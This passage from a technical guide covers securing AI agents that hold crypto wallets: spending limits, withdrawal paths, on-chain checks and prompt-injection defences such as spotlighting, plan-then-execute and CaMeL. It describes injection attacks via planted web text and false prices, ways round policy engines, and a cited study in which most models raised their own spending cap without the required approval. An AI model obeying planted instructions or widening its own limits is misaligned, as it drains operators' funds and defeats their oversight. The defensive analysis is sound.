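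These rules don't guarantee a good price, because the floor on the minimum output is a fixed number that becomes outdated as the price of ether moves.

### Where the rule can live

The easiest place to put a rule is the model's prompt. Under Cobo's installable instructions for agents, the model should act only on direct user instructions, ignore requests in emails or external documents, and confirm before paying a new recipient. Such instructions probably prevent some mistakes, and they can cover matters of judgement that no allowlist can express. But anyone who can put text in front of the model can try to get it to ignore them. They also rely on the model to apply them correctly, so they can't stop it from signing when it fails to.

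An operator can instead put the rule in the agent's own program. LambdaClass' *Ethereum Agent* describes eth-agent, a software library that checks each proposed transaction against spending limits and an optional list of recipients. It can also halt all spending once the agent has used half of its initial balance. The checking code receives only transactions, so text injected into a prompt cannot make it raise a limit.

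LambdaClass claims that the program calling the library cannot bypass these limits, and it compares the wallet to an operating system's kernel. That comparison overstates the protection, because a processor keeps ordinary programs out of the kernel's memory, while a library runs inside the same program as the code that calls it. One of LambdaClass's samples loads the private key into that program. An agent that can run commands or write code could find the key and sign with a different library, and so could an intruder on the same server. The library offers better protection when the model can only choose from a fixed set of tools. LambdaClass also concedes that guardrails are code and that code has bugs, and it is exploring mathematical proofs of its checks.

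A remote signing service keeps the key away from the agent and can check each request against a policy before signing. Many services hold keys in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the rest of the machine can't read. However, the protection depends on the wallet's mode. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, MetaMask's trading limits apply only to wallets on its servers, not to wallets for which users supply their own recovery phrase.

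A policy on a remote service is only as safe as the account that administers it. At Turnkey, top-level users bypass every policy when enough of them act together (the "root quorum"), so the company advises customers to create the agent as an ordinary user from the start. At Coinbase, an API key with the "modify policies" permission can rewrite the rules, so the agent's credentials must not include that permission. The vendor's staff, or an attacker who breaks into the vendor, might also be able to change what the policy engine enforces.

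Until the operator pairs the wallet with Cobo's phone app, Cobo treats the agent as the owner. Any permissions the agent proposes take effect automatically, so the agent can write its own policy.

Approval by email can fail in a similar way. If the agent can read the operator's inbox, it may be able to approve its own requests. Circle, which issues USDC, emails a one-time code to confirm each rule on its agent wallets, and MetaMask sends some approval requests as email links.

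A remote policy can also be bypassed without an administrator. Some services will sign a hash, a short string computed from a message, without seeing the message. The policy engine can't tell what the hash stands for, so its rules on contracts and recipients don't apply. Turnkey warns that no policy can stop a key that is allowed to sign raw hashes from authorising new code for the account. An agent that only trades on Uniswap doesn't need to sign raw hashes, so the operator should not allow it to.

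The last place to enforce limits is the smart account's contract. Every computer that validates the chain runs the contract's code, so neither a thief with the agent key nor the signing vendor can skip its rules. The usual tool is a session key, a temporary key that the account accepts only for certain calls and only until it expires. LambdaClass gives the example of a key that works for one hour and can spend up to 0.1 ether, only at named contracts and within a maximum number of transactions.

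With role-based permissions, the operator writes rules for a role, such as "trader", and assigns keys to that role. The operator can then replace a stolen key without rewriting the rules. A proposed Ethereum standard, *ERC-8118*, would give each agent permission to call named functions, with start and end times and a maximum number of calls.

Smart-account rules can be very narrow. A sample from MetaMask lets a key call "approve" on the USDC contract only with an amount of zero, so the key can cancel approvals but never grant them.

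Anyone who holds the owner key or can upgrade the contract can change these rules, and a bug in the contract can defeat them. Each check adds to transaction fees. The rules are usually public, so an attacker can learn the daily limit and stay just below it. An operator with much at stake can use a remote service to enforce detailed argument rules and the smart account to enforce the recipient rule and the overall caps. An attacker who gets past the remote service would still be bound by the limits in the smart account.

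### ERC-8196, a standard for agent wallets

Each vendor uses its own format for rules, so an operator can't easily move a policy between wallets. *ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), proposed in March 2026, defines a common interface for smart accounts that AI agents use. Ethereum's standards site now lists it as Final, which means the text is settled, however many wallets use it.

The owner registers a policy on-chain, and the contract returns a hash that identifies the policy. To act, the agent signs a message containing this hash, the target contract, the ether value and the call data. The wallet's contract checks the signature and the policy before executing anything. A policy lists permitted actions by name, such as "swap", as well as permitted and forbidden contracts. It also sets a maximum value per transaction, an optional daily maximum, and start and end dates.

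ERC-8196 has no field for a recipient or any other argument, and it states both maximums in wei, the smallest unit of ether. A wallet that enforced only the standard's fields would execute the swap to a stranger, and the maximums would not limit how much USDC went in. An operator who adopts the standard would need additional checks on the recipient and the USDC amount.

Another field requires a risk score from an outside provider. It is called "minVerificationScore" but sets a maximum, because a lower score means lower risk. In the public discussion of *ERC-8196*, Richard, a developer who has deployed an implementation on Base, says this is the easiest part of the standard to get backwards. He warns that the error would turn off the check without any visible failure. His version also determines the action from the call data, so an agent can't label a transfer as a swap.

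Richard had found no public reference implementation and no shared tests. Cronian answered that one exists and that he will upload the implementation. Until developers can test against it, two wallets that claim to follow the standard may enforce different rules.

*A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* (2026) describes one of ERC-8196's competitors, ERC-8226, which was still a draft in August 2026. ERC-8226 gives one agent a time-limited mandate with caps per transaction and in total. A regulated token can enforce these limits in its own transfer check, so they could apply even outside the agent's wallet.

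### When the list is too narrow

A narrow list blocks useful work. If a better vault opens or Uniswap moves to a new router, the example agent can't use it until someone changes the policy. Christodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that system-level controls can reduce an agent's usefulness, and that adapting a policy safely during a task is still an open problem. Having a person review every payment isn't a good alternative. LambdaClass calls an agent under such review "an expensive way to generate transaction proposals".

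The operator can still widen the list by approving a new kind of action once instead of approving each payment. With Cobo, the agent submits the permissions it wants, and the owner sees the purpose, plan, spending rules and duration before accepting or rejecting them. If the owner refuses, the agent can ask again for less. Under MetaMask's *Trading modes*, switching off the allowlists requires the owner's approval through a second factor, but switching them back on takes effect at once. This suits a wallet because a thief has much more to gain from looser rules than from stricter ones.

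ERC-8196 has no way to edit a policy, so to change one, the owner registers a new policy and can revoke the old one. If the new policy is narrower, the owner must revoke the old one, because the agent could otherwise keep using it.

Deliberately widening the key's limits is still risky because the agent writes the proposal. An agent that has read a planted notice may describe the attacker's vault as a routine upgrade, so the operator should check the contract's address against a source the agent did not supply. Frequent requests are also a problem because people who approve ten a day tend to stop reading them.

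For most requests, the delay costs little. A vault that pays two percentage points more would earn an extra 200 USDC a year on the full balance of 10,000 USDC, so waiting a day for the operator to check it costs about 55 cents. A hasty approval could lose the entire balance. Waiting costs more in an emergency, such as when a vault is failing and its depositors are rushing to withdraw. The operator can prepare by adding the vault's "redeem" function to the list in advance, with the agent's own wallet as the only permitted receiver.

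## Removing withdrawal paths and verifying the limits on-chain

An allowlist protects the money only if the operator writes every rule correctly. In the example of the swap to a stranger's address, a missing recipient rule would let an attacker empty the wallet in four days. An operator can rely less on such rules by giving the agent a key that the wallet or exchange never accepts for withdrawals.

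A trading agent has to buy and sell, but it rarely has to send money to anyone. If its key can't withdraw, an attacker can't use it to take the balance directly, whether by planting instructions, altering tool calls or stealing a copy of the key. Testing that a key can't withdraw is also easier than testing a long policy. Someone who controls the key can still cause losses by trading badly, but to profit they have to find a way to gain from the trades.

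This doesn't suit every agent. One that pays invoices has to send money to other people, so its operator still needs recipient lists and caps. A withdrawal path is any action that can directly or indirectly move funds out of the operator's control. Most wallets have several, so blocking the function called "withdraw" isn't enough, even for a trading agent.

### Hyperliquid's agent keys

Hyperliquid is an exchange on its own blockchain where customers mainly trade perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and have no expiry date. Hyperliquid's *Nonces and API wallets* explains that a "master account" can approve separate "API wallets", also called agent wallets, to sign on its behalf. The master account's key is the owner key, and the API wallet's key is the agent key.

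An agent wallet holds no money, despite its name. To create one, the operator generates a new key pair and uses the owner key to sign an approval that names the new address. In *Hyperliquid agent wallets and nonce state machine* (2026), Chainstack, a company that runs blockchain nodes for developers, adds the easily skipped step of reading the approval back from the exchange before the agent starts trading.

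Hyperliquid has two classes of signed message. "User-signed actions" need the owner's signature, while any approved agent key can sign "L1 actions" such as orders, according to *Policies*, a guide from Privy, a company that manages wallet keys for other firms. The table combines this division with the actions in Hyperliquid's *Exchange endpoint* and the signing code of an unofficial Ruby library, *Class: Hyperliquid::Exchange*.

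| Action on Hyperliquid | Key that can sign it |
|---|---|
| Place, change or cancel an order; set leverage | agent key or owner key |
| Move funds between balances within the same account | agent key or owner key |
| Withdraw through the bridge to another chain | owner key |
| Send USDC or another token to someone else | owner key |
| Approve another agent key | owner key |
| Approve a fee for a third party | owner key |
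| Hand the account to a group of keys (a "multi-sig") | owner key |
| Deposit in a trading vault | owner key; unclear for the agent key |

Chainstack's *approveAgent* states that agents can place and cancel orders but cannot withdraw. This is consistent with the format of the withdrawal message, which has fields for a destination, an amount and a time, but none for the account to withdraw from. The exchange presumably debits the account of whichever key signed the message, and the agent key's account is empty.

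Hyperliquid lists a transfer that an agent key can sign, but the destination address must match the source address, so the money moves only between balances of one account. Chainstack's statement that agents cannot transfer funds is therefore slightly too broad.

The last row of the table matters more. A Hyperliquid vault is a trading account that other users can deposit money into. Chainstack lists vault transfers among the L1 actions, and Privy says any approved agent key can sign L1 actions, but neither specifically says that an agent key can deposit into a vault. If it can, an attacker could open a vault, get the agent to deposit there, and then deliberately lose the money in trades against another account he controls. An operator should test this with a small sum before assuming that the agent key can't be used to take money out.

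An action that reserves extra requests at 0.0005 USDC each allows a smaller leak, because the payer can reserve them for another user. Draining 10,000 USDC this way would mean reserving 20 million requests, which would be of little use to a thief. But a list of allowed actions for a "trade-only" key should leave this action out.

Hyperliquid lets a master account approve one key to sign for the master account or any of its sub-accounts, so moving 10,000 USDC into a sub-account doesn't necessarily keep the agent from using the rest of the money. Holding the agent's funds in a separate master account with its own owner key is safer.

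### A fee approval that drained accounts slowly

Developers of trading apps on Hyperliquid ("builders") can collect a fee on orders that users send through their apps. The owner must first approve a maximum fee rate for each builder. OSV's *MAL-2026-3679* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a package that obtained this approval without telling its users.

The package offered access to Hyperliquid from the command line and from AI agents. When a user entered a private key during setup, the package silently signed an approval for a fee of up to 0.1% and hid any errors. It then attached its author's address to every order. OSV reports a charge of 0.01% per order, but the value it quotes from the code would be 0.001% under Hyperliquid's definition of the field. Even at the approved maximum, the fee on a 10,000 USDC order would be only 10 USDC, which is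 easy to miss, but a hundred such orders would cost the user 1,000 USDC.

The package could approve the fee only because its users had given it the owner key. If they had entered only an agent key, the exchange should have rejected the approval. But once the fee is approved, orders signed by an agent key can include it, so replacing the agent key doesn't stop the loss.

### Exchange keys without withdrawal rights

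Conventional exchanges also let customers separate trading from withdrawals. Customers who trade through software create an API key, a credential that the software attaches to its requests, and choose what the key can do. Kraken's *API key permissions* lists four permissions that automated spot trading needs: reading balances, reading open orders, creating or changing orders, and cancelling them. "Withdraw Funds" is a separate permission, and Kraken advises customers not to enable it on a key that only places orders.

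Kraken also recommends accepting the key only from the IP addresses of the customer's own trading system. It claims that this measure alone "prevents almost all key misuse", even after a leak. That may be right for stolen keys, but the restriction doesn't protect against prompt injection, because a deceived agent sends its requests from the approved address.

Kraken holds the money and enforces the permissions on its own servers. A customer can view and test the settings but can't inspect the code that applies them. Anyone who can log in to the account may be able to create a second key with more permissions. The operator should guard the login, and the email account that can reset it, as carefully as an owner key, especially if the agent uses a browser on the same computer.

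### TON's agent wallets

TON, a blockchain with close ties to the messaging service Telegram, takes nearly the opposite approach. In TON's *Agentic wallet contracts*, each agent gets its own wallet contract, which stores the owner's address and the agent's public key (TON calls this an "operator key"). The owner can withdraw the funds, replace the agent key, or disable it by setting it to zero.

However, the agent has full control of that wallet. It can send the whole balance to anyone, and TON warns that it may do so before the owner reacts. The only limit on the loss is what the wallet holds, so TON tells owners to deposit only what they can afford to lose.

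With a separate wallet that holds a small balance, the agent can pay anyone and use any contract, the operator has no policy to maintain, and the owner's main wallet stays out of reach. An operator with 10,000 USDC might keep 9,500 and give the agent 500. Losing 500 USDC may be acceptable for an experiment.

The limit fails if anyone adds money, as strangers did with Lobstar Wilde's wallet, or if the operator refills the wallet automatically. A script that restores the balance to 500 USDC every hour would let a thief take the other 9,500 in 19 hours. Refills should need the owner's approval, or at least have their own daily limit. TON's contracts are also a developer preview that nobody has formally audited, and TON recommends using them on the test network for experiments.

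A small deposit and a trade-only key protect against different failures, so an operator can use both. The deposit limits the loss even if the contract that enforces the key's restrictions has a bug.

### Indirect exits from the example wallet

Hyperliquid gives orders and withdrawals different message types, so it can accept orders from an agent key and refuse withdrawals. An Ethereum wallet can't copy this design directly, because both are contract calls on Ethereum and a swap becomes a withdrawal when it sends the proceeds to someone else's address.

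Suppose a smart account on Base holds the 10,000 USDC and already blocks plain transfers made with the agent key. There may still be seven other ways to move the funds out.

| Exit | How the money leaves | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Token approval | a stranger's address gets a right to take USDC and uses it later | let the agent approve only the router and the vault, for limited amounts |
| Signed permit | a signed message grants the same right without a transaction from the wallet | make the account reject messages signed by the agent key |
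| Ownership transfer | a new owner withdraws everything | let only the owner key change the owners |
| New module | an add-on contract moves funds under its own rules | let only the owner key add modules |
| Replaced account code | the new code leaves out the limits | let only the owner key change the code |
| Bridge | the USDC arrives on another chain at an address the operator doesn't control | leave bridges off the allowlist |
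| Key export | someone copies a key and signs without the policy engine | deny the agent any credential that can export a key |

Approvals are easy to overlook because they remain in force after the operator disables the agent key that signed them, so the operator can still lose money through an old approval. Hyperliquid's *I got scammed/hacked* therefore advises victims to revoke the permissions they have given to contracts as well as move to a new wallet.

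How much a permit grants depends on the token's contract. For this wallet, the operator can more simply check whether the account accepts any messages signed with the agent key. A smart account has no private key, so other contracts call its code to check whether a signature is valid, as defined by the ERC-1271 standard. The code can accept the agent key's signature on permitted transactions and reject it on messages. If the agent needs to sign some messages, such as orders for an exchange that collects them off-chain, the account has to distinguish those from permits.

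Modules extend what a smart account can do. In Safe, a widely used smart account, an enabled module can execute transactions without the owners' signatures. The agent's own restrictions may come from such a module, so the operator can't forbid all modules. But an agent that can add a module can withdraw funds, even if its list of allowed functions includes no transfer function.

The same is true of the power to replace the account's code. Many smart accounts are proxies, small contracts that hold the money but take their rules from a second contract. Whoever can point the proxy at a different contract can remove every limit in one transaction. The vault on the allowlist may be upgradeable too, in which case its administrators could change what happens to the operator's deposit without touching the operator's account.

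Bridging is risky even when the recipient looks right. If an operator lets the agent bridge USDC to "its own address" on another chain, there may be no account at that address, or someone else may own it, because a smart account exists only on chains where someone has deployed it. An operator who wants to use a second chain should set up and check an account there first.

Key export does the most harm when a signing service holds the only key to an ordinary account, because whoever exports that key can withdraw everything without going through the service. With a smart account, the account's rules still apply to an agent key after it is exported.

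### Reading the limits from the chain

The operator can check on-chain whether the agent is able to withdraw, without relying on a dashboard. Anyone with access to a node can read a smart account's owners, code and permissions. The procedure below is for the example account on Base. It takes an engineer perhaps an hour the first time, and a script can repeat most of it.

1. Choose a recent finalized block and use its number in every query. Otherwise the owners might come from one block and the approvals from a later one. Put the same queries to a second, unrelated node provider, because a faulty or dishonest node can return false answers.

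2. Fetch the code at the account's address and compare it with the published code of the version the operator meant to deploy. If there is no code, this is an ordinary account and the chain enforces no limits on its key. If the code is only 23 bytes long and begins with ef0100 in hexadecimal, it is an ordinary account that borrows a contract's code, and its original private key can still override the rules.

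3. Read the list of owners and the number of signatures they need. In Safe, the functions are "getOwners" and "getThreshold". Every owner should be an address the operator recognises, and none should be the agent key. If an owner is itself a contract, read that contract's owners as well.

4. List the modules and every key with delegated powers, then read what each one can do. For the agent key, compare the contracts, functions, recipients, caps and expiry date with the mandate. Some accounts have no function that returns a complete list. In that case, rebuild it from the account's event log, the public record of notices its code has issued since deployment.

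5. Find the outstanding approvals. ERC-20 provides no way to ask a token which addresses a wallet has approved, so search the token's past "Approval" events for the account and then call "allowance" for each address found. Do this for USDC, WETH and the vault's shares, because an address with an approval over the shares can redeem them for USDC. If the account uses Permit2, a shared approval contract from Uniswap, read the allowances recorded there too.

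6. Find out who can change the account's code. Proxies that follow the ERC-1967 standard keep the address of the second contract in a known storage position, but others, including Safe, keep it elsewhere. Then find the function that changes this address and check who may call it. Repeat the check for the vault and the router.

7. If the agent also trades on Hyperliquid, list the account's approved agent keys with the "extraAgents" query. Chainstack shows that the reply gives each key's name, address and expiry time, and GoldRush's *extraAgents* says it is an empty list when the user has approved none. The published example contains only named keys. Since each account can also have one unnamed key, confirm that the query reports it before relying on an empty reply. Check the approved builder fees as well.

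8. Simulate a withdrawal with the agent key and confirm that it fails.

No verification step can find a permit that the agent has signed but nobody has submitted, because the permit leaves no trace on the chain until someone submits it. The operator can only confirm that the account would reject it, for example by signing a harmless test message with the agent key and checking whether the account's code accepts the signature.

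### Testing that a withdrawal fails

An Ethereum node can use "eth_call" to run a call against the state of a chosen block, report the result and discard the changes. This costs nothing and moves no money. For the example wallet, the operator would simulate sending 1 USDC to an unapproved address and expect an error.

An error alone is weak evidence that the policy works, because a badly written request also fails. The operator should first simulate a swap that the policy permits, with the account's own address as recipient, and confirm that it succeeds. The same swap should then fail with a permissions error when only the recipient is changed to an unrelated address. If the error is instead about a missing approval or too little USDC, the simulation hasn't tested the recipient rule.

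The simulation must also go through the smart account, as a real request would. A call from the agent key's address straight to the USDC contract would only test whether that address can spend its own USDC, and it has none. With accounts that follow ERC-4337, requests arrive through a shared contract called the entry point, and many accounts reject calls from nearly every other address. A direct call from the agent key to such an account would fail even if the key had unlimited powers, so the test must pass through the entry point and include a real signature from the agent key.

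The operator can repeat the test for the other withdrawal paths: an approval for an outside address, a vault deposit that credits someone else, a new owner, a new module and an upgrade. A batch that places a forbidden call after a permitted one is also worth testing. Each failure is evidence only about the call that was tried, so the operator still needs to read the code and the permissions to find calls that nobody thought to test.

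On Hyperliquid, the operator can try a small withdrawal with the agent's key on the test network, where the money has no value. Here too, a failure doesn't necessarily show that the limit works. Chainstack explains that when signing software encodes an order incorrectly, the exchange can derive the wrong signer and report that the wallet doesn't exist. A similar mistake could make a withdrawal fail even if the agent's key were allowed to make it. To check for this, the operator should confirm that the same withdrawal goes through with the owner key. The test network may run different software, so it makes sense to repeat the test with a few dollars on the real exchange, where a withdrawal costs $1 and takes about five minutes.

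### Limits that the chain doesn't show

None of this works for rules that an off-chain signing service enforces, because the chain shows only that the account's key produced a valid signature. An ordinary account with a strict policy engine looks the same on-chain as one with no policy.

The operator can read the rules in the vendor's dashboard and send test requests that the rules should block. These checks help, but they rely on the vendor to display and apply the rules honestly, and a refused request doesn't show that the service will keep refusing it. Some vendors also provide an attestation, a statement signed by the processor about which program it is running. This is stronger evidence about the program than a dashboard, but it may not cover the customer's own rules, which the program can load from somewhere else.

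Privy's sample rules for Hyperliquid include one that denies withdrawals and one that denies "sendAsset" transfers. Hyperliquid has other message types for sending USDC, sending other tokens, and sending tokens to its Ethereum-compatible chain. Privy applies a default to requests that match no rule, so these two rules are enough only if the default is to deny.

Even an on-chain reading holds only for the block it came from. Anyone with the owner key, including a thief, could add a module in the next block. The operator therefore needs a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the account gets a new owner, module, approval or code address. Dwellir's *approveAgent payload* suggests similar monitoring for agent keys that a Hyperliquid account's owner did not authorise.

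Most monitors watch event logs, but some changes produce no event. For instance, the network doesn't emit one when an ordinary account switches to a different contract's code. A badly written or malicious contract may also omit events it should emit. Repeating the whole procedure daily and before each large deposit would catch these changes, though possibly after the money is gone.

### Who can change the limits

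If the agent key can raise its own cap, the cap is ineffective, because an attacker can use injected instructions to make the agent raise the cap and then make the payment. So only the owner key should be able to widen limits, add recipients, install modules or approve new agent keys.

The last of these powers can be dangerous even when the signer cannot withdraw funds. Another of Privy's sample rules lets an additional signer approve agent keys for a Hyperliquid account, while other rules forbid that signer to withdraw. Someone who stole the signer's credentials could approve their own key. Hyperliquid allows an approval to last up to 180 days, so the thief could keep trading with the account's money long after the operator had replaced the stolen credentials.

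Separating the keys achieves little if the agent can get the owner's consent by itself. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that nine of ten models raised their own spending cap in at least one run, although a person was supposed to approve the change. An operator should keep the owner key on a separate device that the agent cannot control, such as a hardware wallet, and read the proposed change on that device's screen. For larger sums, the account can require two owners' signatures, so that one careless approval isn't enough.

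### Delays before a change takes effect

A timelock is a contract that makes a change public and applies it only after a waiting period. For the example account, the operator might require 48 hours before a higher cap or a new recipient takes effect. If the monitor reports a change that nobody planned, the operator can cancel it before the wait ends.

The delay has to cover every power that could defeat it. If the owner key can withdraw the whole balance at once, someone who steals it can take everything without raising the agent's cap. If the thief can shorten the delay immediately, he will do that first. And if the stolen key is the only one that can cancel changes, the real owner and the thief can cancel each other's changes indefinitely.

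A long delay on all withdrawals would be dangerous in an emergency, such as a vault failure. One solution is to let the owner withdraw immediately to one preset address, such as the operator's offline wallet, and apply the 48-hour delay to changing that address. A thief with the owner key could then move the money only to another wallet the operator controls, where it would be safe unless he had stolen that wallet's key too.

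Lowering a cap or disabling a key needs no delay and should take effect in the next block. The operator can also give a monitoring program its own key that can only disable the agent key. An attacker who stole the monitoring key could stop the agent from trading, but that would cost the operator much less than losing the balance.

### Revoking a key

On Ethereum, revocation is a transaction, and a thief who sees it waiting may pay a higher fee to get his own transaction in first, so caps still matter. With a limit of 3,000 USDC in any 24 hours, he can take at most 3,000 USDC through capped actions before the revocation takes effect. After disabling the key, the operator should find and cancel any approvals and permits it left behind.

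On Hyperliquid, approving a new unnamed agent key removes the old unnamed one, and approving a key under an existing name replaces the key that had that name. This makes planned replacements convenient, but an operator can accidentally disable the first unnamed key by approving a second one for another program.

Hyperliquid strongly advises against approving an old agent key again. The exchange recognises repeated messages by their nonces, which are usually timestamps, and it may delete a key's nonce history after the key expires, the owner removes it, or the account runs out of funds. If the owner then approves the same key again, someone could resubmit its earlier orders. Hyperliquid rejects nonces more than two days old, so only recent messages should be at risk. Creating a new key is free and avoids this risk.

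A Hyperliquid approval expires after 90 days unless the owner sets another date, according to *Agent wallets and vaults*, nktkas' guide to an unofficial Hyperliquid library. If the mandate lasts 30 days, the approval should also expire after 30 days.

After the operator removes an agent's key, the account keeps any positions the agent opened, and the operator has to close them with the owner key or a new agent key. Hyperliquid also offers a "dead man's switch" that cancels all unfilled orders at a chosen time, at least five seconds ahead. The agent's software can keep postponing that time while it runs normally, so if it crashes, the exchange cancels the orders without a new signed request.

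## Treating outside content as data

Limits on the agent key take effect only after the model has attempted something harmful, and they still allow some harm. An injection that can't make the example agent pay a stranger could still make it swap USDC back and forth until it reaches the daily cap. The problem is worse for an agent that pays invoices, because its allowlist has to grow with every new supplier. Operators can therefore also prevent most harmful requests by building the agent so that outside content doesn't determine which actions it takes.

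The weaker methods ask or train the model to ignore instructions in outside content. The stronger ones put software around the model that prevents a planted instruction from triggering a tool call, even if the model obeys it.

### Asking, marking and training

The simplest method is to state in the agent's standing instructions that web pages, emails and tool outputs are data, and that the model must not follow instructions found in them. Like any rule in the prompt, this works only if the model follows it. A variant repeats the operator's request after each tool output, so that the last instruction the model reads is the operator's.

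Marking, also known as spotlighting, shows the model where outside content begins and ends. The agent's software puts delimiters around the text or encodes it so that it no longer looks like ordinary instructions, and the prompt includes an explanation of the marks. The delimiters should be random, because an attacker who can guess them can write a fake closing mark. Even perfect marking only identifies where the text came from, and the model can still follow instructions in it.

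In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) compared some of these methods on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent ordinary tasks and plants instructions in the data it reads. The banking part has 16 tasks and nine attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
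|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Delimiters around outside content | 36.5% | 77.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 83.3% |
| Choosing the tools in advance | 11.8% | 58.3% |

With 16 tasks and one model, small differences in completed tasks mean little. The attack rates are clearer. About a third of the attacks still worked with either prompt-based defence. Choosing the tools in advance stopped more attacks because the software disables every tool the model didn't pick for the task, though this sometimes included tools the task needed. This defence can't protect a task that is itself a payment, since the payment tool has to stay on.

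Developers can also train a model to prioritize the operator's instructions over any in third-party text. Some methods mark the boundary between instructions and data with special tokens, and others reward the model for ignoring planted instructions. Yu and colleagues cite a 1.9% success rate for AgentDojo attacks on one model trained to resist injections. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) class both this kind of training and prompt wording as heuristics that guarantee nothing. They point out that computer vision researchers have worked for over a decade to defend classifiers against images crafted to fool them and still have no complete fix.

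### Designs in which text cannot choose actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also treat the model as untrusted. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do | What the agent gives up |
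|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | the model turns a request into one of a few preset actions and never sees the results | nothing, if it is in the results | any use of what the actions return |
| Plan then execute | the model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | change the inputs to those calls | changing course after a surprise |
| Map-reduce | a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | distort the answer about its own document | tasks that don't split by document |
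| Dual LLM | one model plans and has tools; another reads and has none | change the values the reader returns | plans that depend on free text |
| Code then execute | the planner writes a program that calls the tools and the readers | change values inside the program | steps the program didn't anticipate |
| Context minimisation | the software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | influence whatever the model extracted before the deletion | replies that fit the user's wording |

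Context minimisation is the only one of these defences aimed mainly at injections in the user's own prompt, for example when someone pastes in text from an attacker's website. The others assume that the prompt is free of injections. If it is, plan-then-execute stops a malicious calendar entry from making an assistant email a stranger, but the entry can still change the body of a planned email to the user's boss.

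Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend building agents for one application and combining patterns. That advice suits the example agent, which needs only a few functions.

### A planner, a reader and labelled values

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, combines the planner and reader with a record of where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL's parts fit together.

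The planner is a model that receives the operator's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never receives web pages, emails or tool output. The reader, a model with no tools, receives outside content and a question, and returns a value of a stated type, such as a number or an email address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and stores the results as variables.

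If the reader model must return a number, it can't pass a sentence back. Other fields have to hold text, so the planner refers to them by variable name without seeing their contents, and the interpreter fills them in when it calls a tool. Instructions hidden in the text therefore never reach the planner. But a value of the right type can still be unsafe, because an attacker's address is also a valid address.

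For this reason the interpreter also attaches a label to every value, listing its sources and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, a short policy function receives the tool's name, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call. With such a policy, an operator could require that every payment's recipient come from the operator's own request.

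A label records how an address got into the call, whereas the recipient rule in a policy engine compares the address with a fixed list. With labels, the operator can pay a new supplier by typing the address into the request, without editing a list, but the agent still can't pay an address it found on a web page.

This design works only if the system correctly identifies the operator's request. If Bankr had used it but still treated Grok's reply as the owner's request, the planner would have written a valid program for the theft, and every value in it would have been labeled trusted. The same could happen if the agent saved text from a web page to its memory and the planner later read that memory as background.

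### A page with a false price

Suppose the example agent has used 1,000 USDC to buy 0.4 ether, at 2,500 USDC per ether. The operator asks it to sell if the price on a certain web page falls below 2,000, and to accept no less than 99% of the page's price. The planner might write this program:

```
page  = fetch(PRICE_PAGE)
price = reader(page, "price of one ether in USDC", number)
if price < 2000:
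    swap(sell = 0.4 ether, buy = USDC,
         minimum = 0.4 * price * 0.99,
         recipient = OWN_WALLET)
```

The page gives the correct price of 2,500, but an attacker has added an instruction telling AI agents to send their whole balance to his address. A conventional agent would read the price and the instruction together and might obey. Here, only the reader sees the instruction. It has no wallet and can return only a number, which can't trigger a transfer because the program doesn't contain one. If the reader correctly returns 2,500, the program ends without a trade.

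Now suppose the page gives a price of 1,000. The number has the right type and doesn't look like an attack. Because 1,000 is less than 2,000, the program sells. It sets the minimum it will accept at 0.4 × 1,000 × 0.99 = 396 USDC, though the ether is worth 1,000 USDC. If nobody interferes, the exchange still pays close to 1,000 USDC, and the operator has only made an unwanted sale. But an attacker who can push down the pool's price just before the swap could make the operator lose up to 604 USDC.

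The attacker could leave the price on the page at 2,500 and plant an instruction telling the reader to answer 1,000. The design keeps the instruction from reaching the planner and the tools, but the reader is an ordinary language model and may follow it.

The design fixes which calls the program can make, in what order and under what conditions, but it doesn't ensure that values from outside content are true. Whoever controls that content can choose any value within the type and range the program accepts, and so control which branches the program takes when it tests the value and what arguments it calculates from it.

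*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls the attack on branches "branch steering" and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner had written steps to dismiss any cookie notices, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as one, and the agent clicked through to a malicious site. A policy function can't easily catch this, because a click at certain screen coordinates has no fixed meaning. A wallet agent is safer with functions such as "swap", whose arguments a policy can check.

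To guard against the false price, the operator could forbid any trade whose conditions or arguments depend on a web page. That rule would block the sale at 1,000, but it would also block every legitimate sale, because the real price comes from the same page. A fixed minimum is more practical. If the operator requested "at least 780 USDC", the largest possible loss would fall from 604 to 220 USDC, though the sale would fail if the real price dropped below 1,950.

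Another option is to have a separate reader extract the price from each of five independent pages and use the median. An attacker who controls two of the pages can't move the median outside the range of the three honest prices. This applies the map-reduce pattern, and it works only if the pages don't copy prices from one another.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in the headline configuration of its own evaluation, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Across six model configurations, the drop in task completion ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points. Successful attacks fell to zero for some of the models.

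In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found a much larger drop in completed tasks. With the policy functions switched on, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished, but CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 attack-free runs (37.5%) with each of two models. Switching the functions off roughly doubled the number of completed tasks but let some attacks through. The exact figure deserves some caution because the 48 runs are three attempts at the same 16 tasks, and Garby and colleagues were testing CaMeL against their own system. Another group found a similar result on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, where CaMeL completed 7 of 21 with its policies on.

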